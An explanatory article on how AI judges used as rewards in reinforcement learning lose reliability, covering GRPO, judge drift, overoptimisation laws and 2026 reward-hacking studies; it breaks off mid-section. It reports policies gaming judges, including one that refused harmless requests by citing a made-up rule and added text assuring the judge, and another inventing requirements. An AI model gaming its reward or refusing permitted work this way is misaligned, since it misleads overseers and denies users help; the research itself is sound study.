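# How reliable AI judges stay when they grade a model that is being trained on their scores

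## What does an AI judge do in a training loop, and what would make it reliable?

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grade can come from an answer key or a set of tests. A research summary, a short story or a reply to a worried patient has no answer key, and human graders are too slow and expensive to mark every answer in a training run. Developers therefore give much of this grading to another language model or a copy of the one in training, usually called an AI judge.

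An AI judge's mistakes distort the reported score when it grades a finished model. If its scores are used for training, the model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs the judge overrates. A judge that was accurate at the start of a run may therefore no longer be accurate near the end.

### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy. At each step the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the update converts the scores into pushes up or down. A common rule for the conversion is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each answer an *advantage*:

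$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others written for that prompt. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of training.

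Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem and only answer A is correct. The judge gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to an answer it rejects.

| Answer | Correct? | Advantage if the judge accepts only A | Advantage if the judge also accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| B | no | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| C | no | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D | no | −0.58 | −1.00 |

If the judge wrongly marks B as correct, training pushes the model towards B as strongly as towards A, the correct answer, instead of pushing it away from B. The push towards A is also about 40% weaker than it would have been with a correct verdict.

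Under GRPO, a judge's errors affect the policy only if they differ between answers to the same prompt. If the judge scores every answer one point too high, the group mean also rises by one point, and subtracting the mean removes the error.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in the judge's scores. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9. Even if the differences of a tenth of a point in the second group are only noise, they affect the policy as much as the two-point differences in the first. (When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the small constant that *OR Else* (2026) includes in the formula prevents division by zero.) The division also gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the verdicts agree. A lone accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, against 1.00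 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts four. A single false acceptance on a hard prompt where all eight answers are wrong is therefore reinforced more strongly than a correct answer on a prompt of moderate difficulty. Some laboratories omit the division. The update in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences in score.

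### What the judge reads and what it returns

Older scoring models return only a number. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these models discriminative. They contrast them with generative models, which write a critique that software then uses to derive the score. The term "AI judge" now usually refers to a generative model.

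Some judges score one answer at a time. Others read two answers and pick the better one, and the training software turns their verdicts into numbers. In *AudioRSI* (2026), where a model that reasons about sound recordings judges its own reasoning, an answer's reward is its average result against the other answers in its group. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an answer that beats two of the other three gets 0.67. Comparing every pair takes more judgments, since eight answers need 28 comparisons but only eight separate scores. But a comparison can separate answers that a pass-or-fail check cannot. The judge in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reads two attempts at a programming task, both of which passed every test, and picks the one that shows better debugging and editing.

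*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges agreed with people more often when they scored answers one at a time than when they compared two answers directly. The paper tested ten language models on pairs of answers that people had already compared. Single-answer scores did better for every model and every dataset that gave a result, even though the paper averaged the pairwise figures over both orders of presentation to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The margin varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement was 79% with single-answer scores and 73% with pairwise verdicts on summaries, and 82% and 60% on harmlessness, while for GPT-4 on helpfulness the two formats differed by a tenth of a percentage point. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and agreement on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee that a judge will work well during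 training, so the result justifies little more than testing both formats.

Judges also differ in what they are given besides the answer. A judge with only the prompt and the answer must in effect solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right. A rubric, a written list of criteria, narrows the task. The largest rubrics come from experts. According to *K-Bench* (2026), HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A reference answer narrows the task further, because the judge can compare the two answers instead of solving the problem. In *Thomson* (2026), the report on a model for specialised professional domains, a judge picks between candidate answers while reading the expert document the question came from, so it can reject an answer that sounds strong but is subtly wrong.

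### From constitutional AI to self-judging models

According to He and colleagues, the idea of training on AI feedback goes back to 2022 work on "constitutional AI" by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues gave a language model a set of human-written principles and had it revise answers and choose between them. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lee and colleagues later compared the two directly, and He and colleagues report that AI feedback cost about a tenth as much as human feedback.

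Two developments in 2024 brought the judge closer to the policy. Guo and colleagues introduced online AI feedback, in which the judge compares pairs of answers that the current policy has just written. The labels therefore describe the policy as it is now, unlike those in a dataset from months earlier. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" to mean that training keeps collecting new examples instead of working through a fixed dataset. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models used one model to both write and label the answers, without a separate judge.

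Large laboratories now routinely use both ideas. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, ranks its own answers in pairs against several rubrics, including a set that the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes as intended to eliminate reward hacking, the practice of raising the judge's score without improving the quality it stands for. Moonshot updates the judge throughout the run on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that its judgment will also improve on tasks without them. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), judges grade not only chat but also coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other artifacts. They score qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance, in addition to the verified rewards, and Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics, again to limit reward hacking. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to the date on Hugging Face's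 *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped the separate scoring model. The policy network itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce answers and judge them at the same time.

Other developers keep the two roles separate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge before training the policy. Several frontier models apply the rubric to each sample answer, and the judge learns to match their median score on each criterion, which reduces the effect of any single model's errors.

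### Reliability and validity

Matching a median makes a judge more consistent, but a consistent judge may still be wrong. Specialists in educational testing therefore distinguish *reliability* from *validity*. Reliability is how much a score would stay the same if something irrelevant changed, such as the run, the wording of the rubric, or which of several similarly able judges gave the score. Validity is how well the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would give perfectly repeatable scores, but they would be nearly useless for most purposes.

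Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases (towards length, flattery or self-praise, for example), and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise unrelated to an answer's content pushes the policy in different directions on different prompts, so it slows learning but largely cancels over many prompts. Bias does not cancel, because it pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Wang and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ while the average true quality stays level or falls.

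The split between the two terms depends on what is varied. Rerunning a single judge will never expose a bias built into it, but swapping in a judge from another family may expose that bias as disagreement. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, estimates how much of the spread in scores comes from each source of variation, such as reruns or the choice of judge. A bias that all the available judges share stays hidden even then, and only a gold label can reveal it, meaning a verdict from an answer key, a test or a careful human. The same problem limits what a developer can learn from rising scores. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on judge-scored criteria, and the policy's scores improved on prompts held back from training. Held-out prompts test whether the policy's learning carries over to new prompts, but not whether the judge was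 right. Because judges from one family scored the policy both in training and in evaluation, the paper acknowledges that the improvement does not rule out reward hacking specific to that family.

Where gold labels exist and the judge simply accepts or rejects, two figures describe its errors. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects, then

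$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,f - p\,m.$$

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. It rejects 4 of the correct answers and accepts 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so it accepts 60 in all. The gap is zero, although the false-positive rate is 10%. At a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), 60 answers in 100 are still correct and the judge still rejects 4 of them, but it now accepts 16 of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 72%, which raises the training reward even though the policy is no better. The gap is now 12 points and the false-positive rate is 40%. Errors that offset each other can leave the gap near zero, so the gap and the false-positive rate are worth reporting together.

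### Policy shift and judge drift

A judge's false-positive rate can climb from 10% to 40% during training for two reasons. One is *policy shift*, where the policy changes the kinds of answers it gives and the same judge sees more of the answers it gets wrong. This happens in any training run that has an effect. The other is *judge drift*, where the judge itself changes and would now give a different verdict on the same answer. A judge with frozen weights and fixed instructions does not drift, apart from random variation between runs. Drift can happen when a developer edits the rubric partway through training, when an outside supplier updates the model behind the judge, and especially when the judge is the policy itself or learns alongside it, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

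The two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* trains a policy that judges its own work. Every ten steps, the developers sampled 200 comparisons and measured how well the policy's verdicts matched those of Kimi K2.5, an outside judge. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, where 1 is a perfect match, and it fell somewhat at later checkpoints. The policy's task results kept improving, so the decline did not ruin the training run, but its cause is unclear. The self-judge may have become worse, later attempts may have become more alike and harder to rank, or Kimi K2.5 may have made more mistakes on them. Giving the self-judge the same set of comparisons at every checkpoint would have isolated judge drift, and gold labels on the new comparisons would have shown which of the two models was wrong.

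A benchmark score from before training is weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be during training. It comes from one run of one version of the judge on a fixed set of answers, mostly from other models, so it doesn't reflect later changes in the judge or the answers that the policy will write at step 500. Liu and colleagues conclude from the existing literature and their own experiments that accuracy on such tests may not match a scoring model's performance in online reinforcement learning, and that many scoring models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Format is one of the things that reinforcement learning changes most readily. An overall accuracy of 90% also doesn't show which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. This matters because errors concentrated in one easily written kind of answer can come to dominate the reward, while the same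 number spread thinly across all kinds would give the policy little to learn from.

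## How can a judge that never changes become less reliable?

A frozen judge can become less accurate just because the model it grades changes. Its accuracy is an average over the answers it receives, and training shifts those answers towards ones it scores highly. Wrong answers that the judge overrates become more common, so a growing share of its verdicts can be mistaken, even though it would still give each answer the same verdict.

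### Why noise fades and bias builds up

Wang and colleagues' sum of true quality, bias and noise helps to show which of a judge's mistakes a policy can learn. Suppose a judge overrates confident answers by 0.1 points, and each comparison between a confident answer and a hesitant one has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. In a single comparison, the noise is usually much larger than the bias. Over $N$ independent comparisons, the bias adds up to $0.1N$, while the noise mostly cancels and totals about $\sqrt{N}$. Both are about 10 after 100 comparisons. After 10,000, the bias is 1,000 and the noise only about 100, and the policy has learned to sound confident.

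Similar reasoning applies to a judge that only accepts or rejects answers. If it randomly accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, correct answers earn an average reward of $1-m$ and wrong ones earn $f$. Training responds to the difference, $1-f-m$, which statisticians call Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the reward, so random errors only shrink the signal to $1-f-m$ of its original size. With $f = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, 70% of the signal remains, before any further scaling from dividing by the standard deviation.

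*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning but don't reverse it while the index is positive. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the index alone would not predict.

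Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeatable errors. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with a perfect checker and then added faults to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because nearly every answer earned full reward. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, one keyword left the model stuck at a middling level, while another drove its accuracy to almost zero because the model adopted a style of answer that went with the word and was usually wrong.

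The same experiments show that a checker with a lower initial false-positive rate can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the resulting policy was worse, probably because the checker consistently pulled the answers in one direction.

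### How optimisation favours rare answers with high scores

Many training methods maximise the average score minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting probability of answer $y$ and $s(y)$ its score. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability must equal the same constant $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

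$$s(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula in this way. The result itself is older, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{s(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence.

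The formula multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{(s_1-s_2)/\beta}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training favours high-scoring answers more strongly. A lead of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.02.

In a hypothetical example, a judge gives correct answers 0.9 and plain errors 0.2, but it gives 1.0 to a rare kind of appealing error. It accepts any answer that scores above 0.5.

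| | Starting policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (score 0.9) | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| Plain errors (score 0.2) | 49% | under 0.1% | almost none |
| Appealing errors (score 1.0) | 1% | 5% | 75% |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Judge's accuracy | 99% | 95% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 98% | 100% |

Mild optimisation helps here because it removes the plain errors. The share of correct answers peaks at about 95.5%, near $\beta = 0.14$, then falls with further optimisation as the appealing errors become more common. The average score keeps rising, so a developer watching only the score would not see the decline. The judge's false-positive rate gives a much earlier warning than its overall accuracy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the judge still judges about 95% of answers correctly, but it accepts nearly every wrong answer that remains.

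Accuracy falls because the judge scores appealing errors 0.1 points higher than correct answers. If it gave both 1.0, correct answers would stay 50 times as likely as appealing errors, and about 98% of answers would be correct at $\beta = 0.02$.

These figures describe the optimum for a given penalty. A real run usually stops before reaching it, the normalisation in GRPO changes the effective size of the score differences, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. The example therefore shows which way training pushes the model, but it doesn't predict the result of a particular run.

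Under the formula, random noise in the judge's verdicts also lowers the accuracy that training can reach. Suppose a perfect accept-or-reject judge starts reversing 20% of its verdicts at random. The average score gap between correct and wrong answers drops from 1 to 0.6. With half the answers correct at the start and $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy's accuracy falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. More training won't recover the difference, because at the optimum the weaker signal already balances the penalty.

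### From a small initial error to a large one

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a general limit on how much an error can grow. The difference between the learned objective and the true one is the average scoring error on the current policy's answers. They prove that

$$|\text{average error now}| \le C \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error at the start}}.$$

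The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the policy's answers have the same distribution as those used to fit the reward, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. In the invented example, each false acceptance counts as an error of 1, so the mean squared error at the start is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.02$, $C$ is about 7.5, so the upper bound on the average error is 0.749, and the actual average is 0.748. An error rate of 1% at the start can therefore rise to about 75%. If the policy moves to answers that were almost absent at the start, $C$ becomes very large and the bound is nearly useless.

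Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, which studies how a neural network learns a reward. A small prediction error on the starting policy's answers doesn't by itself ensure a good final policy, because exponential weighting makes errors matter more where scores are high.

More data from the start of training may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even with unlimited early data, a scoring model that can't represent human preferences exactly will learn the approximation that best fits the early answers. A different approximation would fit the later answers better. Developers don't usually fit a prompted judge to the policy's answers in this way, but they face a comparable problem if they adjust its rubric until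 it works on samples from the first checkpoint.

### A ceiling on the judge–truth gap

When answers are either right or wrong, the judge–truth gap is $(1-p)f - pm$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and $pm$ can't be negative, the gap can't exceed $1-p$, the share of answers that are wrong. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts every answer.

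Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the bound to predict which training runs could develop the largest gaps. The bound limits the gap to 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time, and to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. The gaps Zhou measured came close to the bound only where the policy's accuracy was low.

The ceiling rises if training makes the policy worse. In the invented example, the ceiling starts at 50 points, but at $\beta = 0.02$ the gap is 75 points because only 25% of answers are still correct. A ceiling calculated from the starting accuracy therefore holds only if accuracy doesn't fall. Zhou's main experiment roughly met that condition, since accuracy stayed at about 20%.

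### Overoptimisation before AI judges

The standard reference on this pattern is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured it in reward models, an older kind of judge that outputs only a number. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

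The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score of the kept answer peaks at $d = a/2b$. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score started to fall later. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

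The shape of the curve also helps to separate noise from bias. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of real quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but never turns it into decline. Since the gold scores did decline, something else must have been at work. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers outside the range on which the proxy had learned. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy continues to reward length well past the point where it helps.

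They also varied the KL penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at a given KL divergence, so in their setup it worked much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

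$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Allowing much more divergence than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. They tested the data term with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, and it fit well. Under this law, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

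All these experiments used a model or a GPT-4 win rate as the truth, and none trained a policy against a judge prompted with a rubric. They make it plausible that AI judges would become less reliable, but they don't show when the decline would start.

### Judges that agree at first

The invented judge has a known flaw, but in practice a developer may have several scoring models that look equally good and no way of knowing where each one goes wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuning each of them five times into a reward model. This gave 25 nearly identical reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracies on familiar test data were very close, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

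The reward models disagreed far more once their scores began to influence the output. For summaries and for chat replies, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues then trained a policy to write summaries and compared the models' rankings of its output every 2,000 steps. The correlation between rankings fell during training. It fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Preference data can determine how a reward model scores familiar answers but leave its scores for unusual ones largely to chance. Optimisation then moves the policy towards the unusual answers that one particular model overrates. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because answers of similar quality are harder to rank.

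Language-model judges show signs of the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. That comparison is between different models rather than checkpoints of one policy. In safety testing, *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that changes in the model, attack or scenario often reduced their performance to near chance.

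### When scoring errors do no harm

Some scoring errors have little effect on training, and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, and finds that answers scoring below the policy's average generally don't gain probability. The invented judge gives plain errors 0.2 when they deserve 0, but the average at the start is 0.56, so training still makes those errors less likely.

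Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes can also be harmless, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely change the policy if the misjudged answers are rare enough at the start. The highest starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, but this limit is cautious, and real runs may tolerate far more. The result fits the invented example, where the appealing errors matter little under mild optimisation and dominate under hard optimisation.

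A judge's error can help training when the policy starts out much more likely to write a mediocre answer than the best one. An accurate judge gives the mediocre answer a fairly good score, so the policy concentrates on it first. The policy then has little chance to learn the best answer because it hardly ever writes it. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer deserved a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With accurate scores, the policy got stuck on the mediocre answer, but when they wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

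Training a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once produced a similar effect. With half credit for meeting one constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward taught it both. Half credit worked about as well as the all-or-nothing reward when the constraints were equally easy at the start, and better in some cases when they were not. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network, so it is more useful for explaining such results than for predicting them.

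Errors that arise naturally can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a preregistered study of policies trained on programming tests too weak to catch every bug. False acceptances didn't become more common during training in any of the three model families, or in a follow-up run twice as long. Even so, nearly half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few predictable tasks. Weak tests may also be harder to exploit than a language model judge, since a change of tone or layout can't make a failing program pass.

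A frozen AI judge can also stay reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four other models to adjust a judge's stated confidence to match how often it was right, then froze the judge. Over 100 training steps, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. This shows that a fixed judge need not become less reliable, but the run was short and the policy was small. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could learn little from the scores, whether they were accurate or mistaken.

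From the studies they review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a judge errs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. A judge can be wrong fairly often without much harm if its errors are random, or if the wrong answers it overrates still score below the correct ones. The harm is greater when the policy can reliably write wrong answers that outscore correct ones, even if it rarely does so at first. However, of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

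It is still hard to identify the harmless errors before training. Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. They tested it by training four language models against 13 reward models each. The measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with actual gains stayed below 0.4.

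## What happens when a model is trained against a judge for many steps?

Tests before training predict the outcome only loosely, so the most direct evidence comes from training a policy against the judge and checking it with a second measure that isn't part of its reward. Three studies from 2026 did this. Their second measures were a larger judge, an answer key and a panel of three judges.

### Rising rewards, falling reference scores

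Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, borrowed the design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They made the training judges by fitting Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to those scores. Because the reference judge also graded the finished policies, any gap between its scores and those of the training judges came from imperfect imitation.

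Some of the fitted judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on general instructions with no answer key. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, normally without a KL penalty. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The researchers included a warning in the judges' instructions about answers crafted to win a high score, because trial runs had produced such answers.

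Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger proxies. Even the judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall.

Two common precautions also failed to prevent reward hacking. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties with four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the reward at every weight, as measured by the reference score. They also gave the non-reasoning judge a separate rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge, both during its training and while it scored the policy. Its agreement with the reference judge improved, but the policies still learned to exploit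 it.

### Answers that fooled the reference judge too

The reasoning judges learned in two stages. They first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation. Reinforcement learning then gave them a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the reference judge's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error. The second stage mainly taught the judges to produce usable output. Before it, 5–10% of their verdicts were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

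Policies trained on the distilled judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached high reference scores, improving slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbing steeply. But when the researchers read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests by citing a rule it had made up, then added text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. The steep climb probably began when the policies started producing such answers, so a run of 600 steps might not have revealed the problem.

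The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, still gave the answers high scores after its instructions were rewritten, even when the new instructions targeted this pattern. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with such attacks in mind. The answers also got high scores from a judge outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 36.4%.

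The policy scored lower, at 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include mathematics and software problems. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements the user had not set and then satisfied them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark the competing answer down for missing them.

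Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the reference score still fell late in training, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

Distillation made a large difference. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained on these judges received high rewards but poor reference scores, as did policies trained on non-reasoning judges. One explanation is that a judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so the same answers fool both. A judge trained without that reasoning has more blind spots that the reference judge doesn't share, so the reference judge can give low scores to answers that exploit them. The experiments fit this explanation but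 do not test it directly.

### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policies, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 fixed answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | Policy's reference score late in training |
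|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High, from adversarial answers |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High, from adversarial answers |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table had low reference scores. The 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone and the distilled 4B judge differed by only a tenth of a point in agreement, yet their policies' reference scores ended at opposite extremes. The 738 answers and the judges' training data came from the same pool of other models' answers, so the 738 included nothing that the policies wrote during training.

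Agreement was more informative when only the amount of reasoning varied. Among distilled 8B judges, the agreement score rose from 79.9 for the judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens to 86.0 at 200 tokens and 89.3 at 982. The judge with the shortest reasoning led to the most severe reward hacking, and the one with the longest led to the highest reference scores. But the policies earned those high scores with adversarial answers, so the ranking does not show which judge produced the most useful policy.

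Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar mismatch with ordinary, unfitted judges. They screened 52 models, selected 12 as judges and used them to train small Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics. On hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both matched the verdicts of frontier reference judges with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with the Gemma judge produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, but when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that had started as a copy of itself, the policy finished below its starting score. A judge with an F1 of 0.54 gave poor results, so very low agreement was still a useful warning.

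### Checking against an answer key

A reference judge that praises needless refusals is a poor measure of quality. Zhou avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers, from the GSM8K dataset. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, making the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The main experiment used three random seeds and had two rounds, each with 128 problems and at most 96 updates.

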